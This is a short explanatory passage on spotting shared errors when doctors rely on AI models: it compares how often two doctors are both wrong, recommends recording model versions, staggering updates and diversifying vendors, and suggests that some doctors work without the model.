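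An organisation can look for shared errors by giving two doctors the same cases with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. If each doctor is wrong in 9.7% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both would be wrong in about 9 of 1,000 cases, so 50 would be a clear warning of shared errors. The organisation should also record which model and version contributed to each opinion, to tell which opinions are independent.

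Buying a second model helps only if it makes different errors from the first, and it may not if the two companies trained their models on similar data. The buyer can check by running both models on the same past cases. Offices that share a model can also install updates at different times, so that a new fault shows up in one office before it reaches the rest.

Another option, based on the last row of the table, is to have one of the two doctors work without the model. She will make more mistakes than her colleague, but the two are less likely to make the same ones. If doctors take turns working without it, they also keep practising unaided, and the hospital gets a regular measure of how well they still do.
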